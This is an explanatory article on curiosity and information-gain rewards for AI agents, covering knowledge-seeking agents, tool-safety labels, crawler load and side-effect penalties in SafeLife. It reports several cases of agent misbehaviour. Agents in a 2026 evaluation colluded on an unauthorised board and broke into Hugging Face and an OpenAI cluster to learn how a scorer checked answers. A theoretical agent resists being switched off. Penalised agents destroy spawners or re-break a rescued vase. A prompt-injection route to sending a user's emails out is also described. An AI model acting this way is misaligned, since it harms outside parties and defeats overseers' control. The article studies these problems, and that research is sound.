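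Belikov calls the general problem "camping on a toy", thinks it affects all information-based rewards, and doubts that changing the agent will solve it. Belikov instead proposes making energy scarce. Every action would use energy, and an agent running low would move more weakly and erratically until it found food. Belikov outlines a predator-and-prey environment to test this but reports no results. The remedy suits empowerment, because an erratic body gives the agent less control. For information gain it could partly backfire, since an agent that cannot predict its own movements learns more each time it observes where it has ended up. The energy cost would also apply to walking to the next room to look inside, not only to throwing the die.

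The alternative is to stop rewarding the agent for resolving uncertainty it has created. A designer could reward only the net fall in uncertainty from before an action to after the following look, so that a throw and a look would cancel out. But a particle that wandered while the agent was looking elsewhere would also reduce the reward, which brings back the reason to stop the particle. The do-nothing comparison avoids this by penalizing only uncertainty that would not have arisen had the agent done nothing. The particle's wandering then carries no penalty, and each throw of the die carries a penalty of ln 6, exactly the reward for the next look. Neither Belikov nor Rhinehart and colleagues test a reward of this kind.

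## The knowledge-seeking agent: information that only an experiment can give

Several researchers have worked out what an idealised agent would do if its only reward were learning how its world works. Such an agent gains nothing more from throwing a die once it knows the odds, because it is rewarded for learning the laws that govern the die, not the result of each throw.

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed the first such agent. It has no teacher and no task, and its goal is to explore its entire world. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives each one a prior weight. When an observation contradicts a program, the agent discards that program. If ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs that still fit the history h, the agent's utility is

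u(h) = −ρ(h),

as Ring and Orseau write it in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. The agent plans to make ρ as small as possible at some fixed distance in the future. Suppose four programs remain, each with weight 1/4. An experiment that separates them two and two leaves a weight of 0.5. One that separates a single program from the other three leaves 1/4 × 1/4 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 0.625 on average, so the agent chooses the even split.

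Every program on the list is deterministic, which is a problem if the world is random. Each coin toss contradicts some of the remaining programs, so the agent can keep discarding programs without ever learning anything useful. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau said that this agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

### Hypotheses that allow for chance

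Orseau and colleagues removed this fault in 2013 with the KL-KSA, or Kullback–Leibler knowledge-seeking agent, whose hypotheses can themselves involve chance. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, write out its value function. In simpler notation, the value of a plan π after a history h is

V(π) = Σ w(ν | h) Σ ν(e | h, π) log₂ [ν(e | h, π) / ξ(e | h, π)].

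The first sum runs over hypotheses ν about the environment, and w(ν | h) is the agent's current confidence in each. The second sum runs over the sequences of observations e that the plan might produce. ξ is the agent's overall forecast, the average of the hypotheses weighted by w. The result is the expected information gain, in bits, about which environment is the true one. A hypothesis covers both the laws of the world and any facts fixed at the start, so the agent also gains information by reading a sealed letter.

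Tossing a coin that the agent knows to be fair is worth nothing, because the ratio in the formula is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, the first toss is worth 0.31 bits, and later tosses are worth less as the agent finds out which coin it has.

Orseau and colleagues were mainly interested in the case where the list contains every computable environment, with more weight on simpler ones. No computer can do that calculation exactly. Leike and Hutter proved that an algorithm can approach a nearly optimal plan through a series of guesses that eventually settle, but nobody running it could tell when they had. The KL-KSA is therefore useful for studying what behavior the reward encourages, but it can't be built.

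### A box that forges observations

Ring and Orseau asked whether such an agent would deceive itself. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent can send the box any program, and the box uses it to rewrite each observation before the agent receives it.

An agent that reads its reward from its observations will program the box to show the maximum reward. It will start doing this by the time its confidence that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r), where r is its average reward without the box and the maximum is 1. For r = 0.5, that threshold is two-thirds. An agent with a goal will fake the evidence that it has reached the goal. An agent rewarded for correct predictions will replace its observations with something easy to predict, and so will no longer observe the world.

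The knowledge-seeking agent has no such use for the box, because it already knows what it told the box to display, and so the display cannot help it decide between hypotheses about the world outside. Ring and Orseau conclude that it will not "consistently" use the box, though it may still try the box to see how it works. They call this an argument, not a proof. It concerns an agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They also used the 2011 utility, which an agent can still satisfy by observing noise.

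Orseau argues in the interview that an agent cannot put new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would put there. This is right for a picture that the agent composes itself. It holds for a thrown die only if the agent is rewarded for information about fixed laws.

A count-based reward gives no comparable protection, since an agent could program the box to show it one unfamiliar picture after another. But an agent that gains nothing from forged pictures has to get its information from the real world, and may have to change the world to do so.

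### Two lights that agree

Suppose a machine has two lights, A and B. At regular intervals, each light goes on or off with equal probability, and the two match with probability 0.9. The agent knows that one light controls the other but not which, so it gives "A causes B" and "B causes A" probability 1/2 each.

Under either hypothesis, both lights are on 45% of the time, both are off 45% of the time, and each of the two mismatches occurs 5% of the time. Because the hypotheses predict the same observations, the agent gains 0 bits about the direction by watching, no matter how long it watches.

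Now the agent switches A on by hand. If A causes B, then B comes on with probability 0.9. If B causes A, the agent has merely overridden A's usual cause, and B is on with probability 0.5 as before. The overall forecast for B is 0.7. With H(p) as the entropy of an event of probability p, the expected gain is

H(0.7) − ½H(0.9) − ½H(0.5) = 0.881 − 0.234 − 0.500 = 0.147 bits.

If B comes on, the agent's confidence that A causes B rises from 0.5 to 0.64. If B stays off, it falls to 0.17. A second trial adds 0.121 bits on average and a third adds 0.101. With more trials, the total approaches 1 bit.

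The direction was already set before the agent did anything, so discovering it counts as observation-seeking novelty. But as with the sealed letter, the agent must change something to discover it. The example is deliberately designed so that watching alone doesn't reveal the direction. Watching could be enough if B always lagged a moment behind A, or if the agent saw a technician flip A.

The calculation does not depend on whether the agent can undo what it did. Suppose it can force A only by cutting A's wire. The light then stays dark permanently, and every later flicker of B is another trial at no extra effort, so the irreversible experiment may even be more convenient than a reversible one.

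With more variables, an agent needs more experiments, but perhaps fewer than one would expect. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, show that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough to identify all the causal relations among N variables, and that in the worst case no smaller number is enough. They assume no hidden variables, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases the experimenter sees. Each experiment may randomise any number of variables at once and includes enough trials to establish the resulting statistics.

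For 1,024 variables, the formula gives 11 experiments. An agent that may randomise only one variable at a time needs 1,023. With a limit of 32 variables per experiment, Eberhardt and colleagues' formula gives 111, but these can involve as many as 3,552 separate randomisations, more than three times as many as randomising one variable at a time. An agent that wants to run as few experiments as possible would therefore randomise many variables together, while an agent penalised for each randomisation would do better to randomise them one at a time.

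### Traps, and damage that is not a trap

Orseau and colleagues show that the KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Leike and Hutter point out that a Bayesian agent pursuing ordinary reward generally learns only the consequences of its own behavior. A KL-KSA expects to gain information from trying any sequence of actions whose results it is still unsure of, so it has a reason to keep experimenting until it can also predict the results of actions it leaves alone. Once it has learned how glass breaks, perhaps by dropping other things, it can predict what would happen to the last vase in the house and has no need to drop it.

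The 2013 paper also shows that the agent avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. Orseau describes a trap as a place where all the agent's observations would be the same whatever it did. The agent values only information, so a known trap, where it can learn nothing, has no value to it. This result does not by itself guarantee safety, because the definition of a trap covers only the agent's future learning, not the condition in which the agent leaves the world.

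An agent might have a library of ten unread books, each containing 3 bits that it cannot find elsewhere. Burning the library would teach the agent 1 bit about how old paper burns.

| Plan | Information gained | Library afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Burn it at once | 1 bit | Destroyed |
| Read everything | 30 bits | Intact |
| Read everything, then burn it | 31 bits | Destroyed |

The agent protects the library until it has read all the books. After that, it can gain one bit of information by burning the library. Only other readers would lose anything, since the agent can leave and go on learning elsewhere.

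Destroying the agent or switching it off for good, however, is a trap. Ring and Orseau consider a world that can rewrite the agent's program, and argue that a knowledge-seeking agent must prevent this to keep choosing its actions intelligently. In their words, the threat of death makes the agent "somewhat more timorous". The property that keeps it out of pits could also lead it to resist people who want to turn it off.

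The design of the environment determines whether even the agent's own destruction is a trap. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested several rewards in a grid with lava, which kills the agent, and ice, on which it slips at random. The agent rewarded for information gain alone discovered more of the grid than any other. It also died often, because it kept returning to the ice to learn how it would slip, and slid into the lava. Death ended the episode, but the agent started again with everything it had learned, so dying delayed it without reducing what it could learn later. An agent rewarded for empowerment stayed where it started and never died. Adding the two rewards produced more discoveries per death than information gain alone.

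### A reward that runs out

Each extra trial with the lights was worth less than the one before. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume that the next state is

s′ = f(s, a) + ε,

where f is an unknown but fixed function of the state and the action, and ε is normally distributed noise of constant variance. The agent's prior must not rule out the true function or its close neighbours, and the data must be capable of telling true from false. Under these conditions, the information gain from another transition goes to zero as transitions accumulate.

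The fading can be slow. With additional assumptions about the smoothness of f and the agent's prior, Caron and colleagues find that the reward falls at the rate

n^(−1/(2 + D/α)),

where n is the number of transitions, D the number of inputs to f and α a measure of its smoothness. With two inputs and α = 2, the exponent is −1/3, so a tenfold drop takes 1,000 times as much data. A function with 26 inputs and the same smoothness, about the size of the walking-robot problem of Houthooft and colleagues, would need 10¹⁵ times as much. The rate applies to data that arrive passively, and an agent that picks its experiments well may do better. The theorem also does not cover worlds whose laws keep changing.

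Still, an agent is easier to restrain when its reward runs out. If it starts with H bits of uncertainty about fixed laws and receives β points per bit, its total reward cannot exceed βH. A penalty larger than βH for a damaging act will therefore deter that act, however informative it is. An agent rewarded for surprise has no such ceiling, because repeated coin flips remain surprising.

Below the ceiling, the agent may find it worthwhile to cause damage once. Suppose it does not know whether cups of a certain make shatter or bounce, and gives each a probability of 1/2. It receives 10 points per bit and loses 8 for each broken cup. If one drop is enough to find out, the agent gains 10 points from it and loses at most 8. It then leaves the other cups alone, because another drop would teach it nothing and so earn no reward, but the first cup may already be broken.

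Even that depends on how the agent generalises. If its model treats the result of dropping each cup as a separate unknown, dropping each one yields a new bit of information, so the agent will drop them all.

### Trying everything

A fading reward does not by itself limit how many dangerous things an agent tries. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that pursue ordinary task reward but explore thoroughly enough to be "strongly asymptotically optimal". In any computable environment, such an agent's expected future reward approaches the best it could obtain from its current situation. This standard does not require the agent to avoid traps, since an agent stuck in a pit can meet it by doing as well as possible from there.

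Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes that no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, "incapacitated".

The proof relies on the fact that no amount of evidence can rule out a future reward. Suppose the agent has tried some sequence of actions a thousand times without benefit. There is a computable world exactly like this one except that the 1,001st attempt brings maximal reward forever. An agent that stopped at a thousand would do badly in that world, so an agent guaranteed to do well in every computable world has to keep trying every sequence of actions, infinitely often. If one of those sequences carries a 1% risk of destruction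 each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts at it is about 0.7%.

Cohen and colleagues wrote about agents that destroy themselves, but the theorem holds for any event, including the breaking of the last vase. An agent this thorough will eventually break that vase unless it becomes permanently unable to reach it.

The theorem applies to agents that borrow the KL-KSA's method of exploring, though not directly to the KL-KSA itself, which has no task reward. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced one such agent, Inq. Inq considers "expeditions", plans of various lengths that each maximise expected information gain, and starts one with a probability proportional to that gain. This probability goes to zero as Inq learns, but the number of expeditions can still grow without limit. If the expected gain at step t were 1/t bits and Inq explored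 with probability 1/t, it would expect to collect only about 1.6 bits in total, while the expected number of expeditions would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no upper bound.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for something other than this kind of optimality. They note that AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs, may stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile, and they consider this reasonable. Their proposed agent, Mentee, still uses expected information gain to decide when to explore, but it lets a mentor, who might be a person, choose the exploratory actions. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to ask the mentor what to do. Because the mentor chooses the exploratory actions, Mentee's experiments are only as careful as the mentor is.

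### How current agents estimate the reward

A practical agent cannot keep a list of every computable world, but Caron and colleagues show that it can instead use disagreement among an ensemble of prediction networks, each standing in for one hypothesis. The expected gain is the entropy of the ensemble's average forecast minus the average entropy of the individual forecasts. The two-lights example used this calculation with an ensemble of two, whose forecasts were the same for everything the agent could see by watching but differed on what would happen if it set A.

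The quality of the estimate is limited by how much the networks in the ensemble differ. If they were trained only on observations of the lights changing on their own, they might all predict that B will follow A when the agent switches A by hand. Their predictions would then agree on the one experiment that could show they were wrong.

*CIG* (short for "conditional information gain") adds a correction for repetition. The agent plans by imagining sequences of 15 steps, and the reward for step t is

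r = log(K + σ²d − R).

K is the ensemble's disagreement at that step, σ²d is an allowance for noise, and R is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the same plan already account for. If K = 4 and σ²d = 1, the reward for the first step is log 5, or 1.61. If the second step would test exactly the same gap in the agent's knowledge, R is 4²/5 = 3.2 and the reward drops to log 1.8, or 0.59. If it would test an unrelated gap, R is 0 and the reward stays at 1.61. An agent planning to drop two identical cups would thus assign the second drop little more than a third of the first drop's reward, before dropping either cup.

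In a maze of seven rooms, this reward produced about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore, which uses the same ensemble but scores each step separately. In a harder maze with obstructed doors, a method that seeks varied states did about twice as well as CIG. The simplifications that make the reward computable also stop it from being a strict bound on information gain, so the theorem of Caron and colleagues does not automatically apply to it.

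The tests include control tasks in which an agent scores by covering as many arrangements of several objects as it can. In these tasks, an agent that rearranges the objects more has explored better, and rearranging them carries no penalty.

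## Software agents: reading, writing and acting to obtain information

A language-model agent that uses a computer produces text, some of which consists of commands that other programs carry out, such as opening a web page, searching a mailbox or deleting a file. Engineers already sort such commands by whether they change anything, to determine which ones software that fetches pages or calls tools automatically can run or repeat without asking anyone. The Unix planner of 1994 similarly distinguished listing a directory from emptying it.

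### Safe requests on the web

Every request to a web server specifies a method. GET requests a copy of a page, POST sends data for the server to process, PUT replaces what is stored at an address, and DELETE removes it. *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) defines a method as "safe" if its defined meaning is essentially read-only, so that the client (the browser or program making the request) neither requests nor expects a change of state on the server. Reasonable use of a safe method should also cause no harm, loss of property or "unusual burden". GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE are safe.

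This definition concerns only what the client asks for. Most servers add a line to a log after each request, which might fill the storage and make the server fail, but Fielding and colleagues still call the request safe. Clicking on an advertisement is also a safe request, though it often charges the advertiser. Fielding and colleagues reason that nobody can hold a client accountable for side effects it did not request. Accountability plays no part in the do-nothing comparison, so both the full log and the advertiser's bill would count as effects of the request.

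A GET request can delete a page. Some editing software puts the action in the address, as in "page?do=delete", so a program that follows every link to check that it works will delete pages by accident. The standard requires the site's owner to block such actions when they arrive by a safe method such as GET, but the client cannot tell from the method whether the owner has done so. An agent with a count-based reward would have the same problem as the link checker, because it would follow the link for being new.

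A second category, "idempotent", covers methods for which several identical requests should have the same effect as one. DELETE is idempotent because a second deletion changes nothing further, but it is not safe because the first removes the page. A program can retry an idempotent request after a lost connection, but the first attempt may already have done damage.

### Labels on an agent's tools

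The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard through which language-model applications use tools that other programs, called servers, provide. A server can attach labels to each tool, which Model Context Protocol (2026) describes on the project's blog:

| Label | Question it answers | Assumed answer if the label is missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unmodified? | No |
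| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something, not just add to it? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside entities, such as websites? | Yes |

The server's developers set these labels. An application can use them to decide when to consult its user. It might run a read-only tool immediately, but show the user a list of files before a tool deletes them.

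Labels can be false, since a server can call a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files. Under the protocol, applications should therefore distrust labels unless they trust the server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, says that applications should never use labels from an untrusted server to decide whether to use a tool. When the labels were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what an application could do with information it couldn't trust. The compromise was to call every label a hint. For a guarantee, the Model Context Protocol post recommends network controls or a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent's commands can reach.

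Even accurate labels leave out some risks. A change that only adds something may be impossible to undo. For example, an email adds a message to someone's inbox that the sender usually can't take back. A tool's risk also depends on which other tools the agent has. The post cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and language models cannot reliably tell them from their user's instructions. An agent with all three might read the page and then send its user's private emails to the attacker.

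In the planning formalisms, a sensing action changed only what the agent knew. For a language-model agent, reading can also change what it tries to do next, so using a read-only tool can still lead the agent to alter its environment.

### When many reads add up

Agents can change the world through a large number of reads, even if none of them follows a hidden instruction. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, serves about 25 billion page views a month from two primary data centres and five caching centres. The caching centres keep copies of recently requested pages close to readers. When a page has no nearby copy, a primary data centre must supply it, which uses far more resources.

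Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, report that bandwidth for downloading images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. They attribute the growth largely to programs that collect images for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. By those figures, a bot's page view caused, on average, about 3.4 times as much of this traffic as a person's.

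The difference comes from what bots read. People tend to want the same pages at the same time, so the caches serve them well, while crawlers also read pages that hardly anyone visits. The companies running these crawlers want training data, and there is no sign that the crawlers use a curiosity reward. But an agent with a count-based reward would probably also seek out obscure pages as readily as popular ones.

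Mueller and colleagues say that the steady load from crawlers also left Wikimedia with less capacity to absorb surges in human traffic. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page received more than 2.8 million views in a day, and many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users.

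The crawlers had this effect without editing any articles. A single GET request places no unusual burden on a server, but millions of them can. A penalty that excludes effects too small to notice would therefore be zero for each request and zero in total.

The foundation's own choices may have contributed. In a comment on the article, the Wikipedia editor HaeB pointed out that Wikimedia had offered no public bulk copy of its media files for over a decade, so anyone who wanted the whole collection had to request the files individually. Mueller replied that bots also scrape material that is available in bulk. A bulk copy would give a reader the same information with less load on the servers, so the effect of reading depends on how the reader gets the information as well as on what the reader learns.

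In March 2026, *Add support for new global API limits* (Tweed, 2026) reported that automated requests were still causing "unsustainable load". About a third of requests to Wikimedia's programming interfaces came from unidentified software. The foundation introduced rate limits, with the strictest for anonymous requests. These limits restrict how fast a program can read, but not which pages it chooses.

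Agents that look things up for a user can also put heavy loads on servers. heise online's *AI crawlers can overload servers* reports an analysis by Fastly, a company that delivers and protects websites. In one case in 2025, a bot fetching pages to answer users' questions sent a single site 39,000 requests a minute at its peak.

### Breaking in to learn how a test was scored

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking part in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation in which each agent must exploit a given software weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with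 one another.

The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack. METR reports that agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway, partly because they expected the results to be useful to the whole group.

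Many of the agents already had a way to produce the secret string. Based on the published description of the test, they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained it in the intended way, and they wanted to know how that check worked. METR judges this a more important motive than stealing answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, calling it a primary driver, but also describes agents continuing the attack because of their beliefs about the scorer.

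The judgement about motive is based mainly on the agents' written reasoning. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. These were too many to read unaided, so the team relied on help from AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes.

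OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check, so the attack could not improve the agents' scores. By July 13, the end of the period METR examined, the agents had obtained limited private data from Hugging Face but had found no general way to fool the scorer. Over the following days, they gained control of a research cluster at OpenAI. The company detected the activity on July 19, then began stopping the evaluation, locked away the main model involved and delayed some of its training runs.

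No curiosity reward is known to have been involved. OpenAI names four contributing patterns: cheating to obtain reward, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals. The agents sought information because they expected it to help them pass.

The case still matters for the distinction between the two kinds of novelty, although neither METR nor OpenAI draws it. The scorer's design was fixed before any agent started work, and the agents could have learned all they wanted to know about it from a page of documentation. Instead, they sought that information by altering other people's computers. The sealed letter had the same structure, except that here the barriers were meant to keep the agents out. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results could help the others.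 They were willing to run an irreversible test for the information, as a knowledge-seeking agent might be.

A penalty that outweighs a knowledge-seeking agent's limited reward might not have been enough here. When an agent needs information to complete a task, the reward for the task determines the information's value, so a single bit about the scorer could be worth as much as passing. Sandboxes don't fully solve the problem either, since OpenAI's agents were working in sandboxes when they reached the outside world.

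### Rewarding a model for improbable text

Some developers train language models with curiosity rewards, but the novelty rewarded can be neither observation-seeking nor world-altering. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* ("curiosity-driven exploration"), trained models on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Such training often makes a model settle too early on a narrow set of approaches. The team first tried a reward based on counts within groups of similar solutions, but most solutions fell into the same few groups, so the counts were not very informative.

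Their main alternative pays for text that the model itself considered unlikely. If the model answers a question q with the tokens (words or pieces of words) o₁ to o_T, the bonus is

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | earlier tokens, q),

where π is the probability that the model gave each token before choosing it. This resembles the Shannon reward, −log p, but there p was the probability of an observation. Here it is the probability of the model's own action.

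Dai and colleagues cap the bonus so that a strange wrong answer can't become profitable. The total reward is

r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB),

where r is the reward for the answer, α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap, and ω is a weight that typically falls during training. As an illustration, suppose ω and α are 1, κ is 3, and an answer earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong:

| Answer | Every token had probability 0.9 | Every token had probability 0.5 |
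|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.11 | 1.33 |
| Wrong | −0.89 | −0.67 |

The model's reward is highest for a correct answer to which it gave low probability and lowest for a confident mistake. Dai and colleagues prove that training with this bonus accordingly strengthens unlikely correct answers more than likely ones, and weakens errors more when the model was confident in them.

They also test a second bonus, based on disagreement among several estimates of the reward that a partly written answer will earn. In a simplified mathematical setting, they show that this disagreement matches a count-based bonus. The disagreement measures uncertainty about the answer's score, which the model can reduce by finishing the answer and having it marked. Overall, their method raised scores by about 3 points on tests drawn from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students.

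When a model writes an unlikely line of algebra, it gets no new information about the world and changes nothing outside its own answer. The first bonus would have different consequences for an agent with tools, which Dai and colleagues do not test, because some of that agent's text would be commands. B depends only on how improbable the text was, so two equally improbable commands would earn the same bonus even if one listed a directory and the other deleted it.

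## SafeLife: what impact penalties charge for

An impact penalty should penalize an agent for deleting a directory but not for listing its contents. Researchers have tested several such penalties in SafeLife, a game made for testing them.

### A game that scores side effects separately

SafeLife is built on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, a live cell with fewer than two or more than three live neighbours dies, and every other cell stays as it is. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) adds an agent that can walk in four directions and create or remove a live cell next to it. Depending on the level, the agent earns 3 points for each live cell it adds to a blue goal area or 1 point for each red cell it removes. It earns 1 more point for leaving through the exit.

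Most levels also contain green patterns that are unrelated to the task. They are often fragile, and the agent neither gains nor loses points by destroying them. Some levels have spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random. If the agent walks through a yellow pattern, new growth soon covers the damage, but a broken green pattern stays broken. The agent also freezes the eight cells around it, so it can disturb a moving pattern just by approaching for a closer look.

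To score side effects, the game runs a copy of the level in which the agent never acts. It collects 1,000 successive states from both the played level and the copy, then compares how often each square held a cell of a given colour. The score is the smallest total penalty for moving, adding or removing cells until the two match. The penalty is 0.20 for moving a cell one square, 0.76 for moving it five, and 1 for adding or removing it. Because the comparison uses averages over many states, two random yellow patterns of similar density count as nearly the same.

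The agent never receives this score during training. Wainwright and Eckersley consider it cheating to penalise damage to green cells specifically, because designers outside the game cannot know in advance which side effects will matter. A penalty used in training therefore has to treat all colours alike.

### Paying for every difference

The simplest penalty compares the board with its starting state:

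penalty = λ × (number of cells that differ from their starting value).

The agent pays λ when a cell changes and gets λ back if the cell returns to its starting value. Goal cells and the agent's own cell don't count. Wainwright and Eckersley tested this penalty on 100 levels of each type. These are the results for removing red cells, where the score for disruption runs from 0 to about 1:

| Level | λ | Task performance | Steps taken | Green disruption | Yellow disruption |
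|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 69 | 0.27 | – |
| No spawners | 1.0 | 0.70 | 153 | 0.19 | – |
| No spawners | 2.0 | 0.53 | 562 | 0.10 | – |
| Spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Spawners | 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Spawners | 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without spawners, the agent does less damage as the penalty grows, but it also gets less done. With spawners, a mild penalty makes the agent far more destructive. The unpenalised agent has a yellow score of about 0.1, which is sampling noise that even an idle agent would show, so it leaves the yellow patterns more or less alone. At λ = 0.5, the score is 0.91 and the agent spends nearly all of its 1,000 steps in the level.

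The cause is that the penalty measures change from the starting state. Each new yellow cell counts as a change, so the agent is penalized for cells it did not create and can reduce the penalty by erasing them. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that such an agent would rather destroy the spawners than let them make new patterns. The benchmark's web page, Partnership on AI's *SafeLife*, also warns that the agent may destroy random generators "in order to quiet the environment". The damage stops only at λ = 1.5, and by then the agent does almost nothing.

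The niche-creation reward had a similar effect in TwoRoom, but there the designers wanted the particles stopped. In SafeLife the same behaviour is an unintended result of penalising side effects.

### Which world to compare with

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed that much of this trouble comes from the choice of baseline. In their general form, the agent receives

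r − β · d(s, b),

where r is the task reward, s the current state, b the baseline state, d a measure of the difference between them, and β the strength of the penalty.

One of the small gridworlds used to test three baselines represents a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent has to reach a goal square and can get there just as quickly with or without knocking the dish off the belt. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized once the customer has eaten, because the uneaten dish can't be restored. It can avoid the penalty by knocking the dish off the belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent isn't penalized for leaving the dish alone, because the customer would have eaten it anyway.

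The trained agents behaved accordingly. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is removing the dish, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. The two more sophisticated penalties described below lowered the score to 0 with the starting-state baseline and raised it close to 1 with an inaction baseline.

But inaction can also be a poor standard. In another gridworld, the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent keeps being penalized for it. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

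Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid this with a "stepwise" inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it happens, and has no reason to undo it later. But comparing the two worlds right after the action would miss delayed damage. A vase that the agent has just placed on the belt is still whole, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent skipped its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare how the two worlds would unfold if the agent did nothing from that point on.

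Doing nothing is also not always safe. An agent driving along a winding road would crash if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that such an agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley add that it might take its hands off the wheel as the least disruptive option. A baseline can also become outdated. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures an AI adviser's influence against how a person would act without it, and points out that the person's unaided skill may decline from disuse.

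### Relative reachability

A count of altered cells gives the same result for a box that the agent has pushed aside and a box that it has wedged into a corner forever. Relative reachability is meant to tell them apart. It asks how much harder it has become to reach each possible state of the world:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. If transitions are deterministic and the shortest route takes n steps, R is γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If there is no route, R is 0. Because of the maximum, the agent is penalized for lost reachability but not rewarded for gains.

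Suppose a vase can be on shelf A, on shelf B or broken. In one step, the agent can move an intact vase to the other shelf or break it, but it cannot repair a broken one. The vase starts on shelf A and would stay there if the agent did nothing.

| Action | Penalty at γ = 1 | Penalty at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the vase to B | 0 | 0.03 |
| Break the vase | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Without a discount, the agent incurs no penalty however often it moves the vase. A discount adds a small penalty because, after moving the vase, the agent would need an extra step to return it to A.

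A cruder measure depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues show why this isn't enough with an example in which a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push the box sideways or, on a shorter route, down into a corner. It can't exactly undo either push, because it ends up on the other side of the box. The cruder measure therefore gives both pushes the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter route, leaving the box stuck in the corner. Relative reachability penalizes the corner push more, because a box in a corner rules out more later states, so the agent takes the longer route.

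Relative reachability resembles empowerment, the reward for influence over later observations, but it has a separate term for each state, so gains in some states cannot cancel losses in others. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that swaps the sushi on the belt for a vase. Its empowerment may stay the same, since it has lost some possible futures and gained as many others. In that case, a penalty for lost empowerment would not account for the destroyed sushi.

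Relative reachability is impractical in SafeLife because it compares every state with every other, and a level has billions of states. Even one billion states make a billion billion ordered pairs. Spawners make this harder because the agent almost never sees the same state twice. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is not tractable beyond gridworlds, and suggest using a set of representative states instead.

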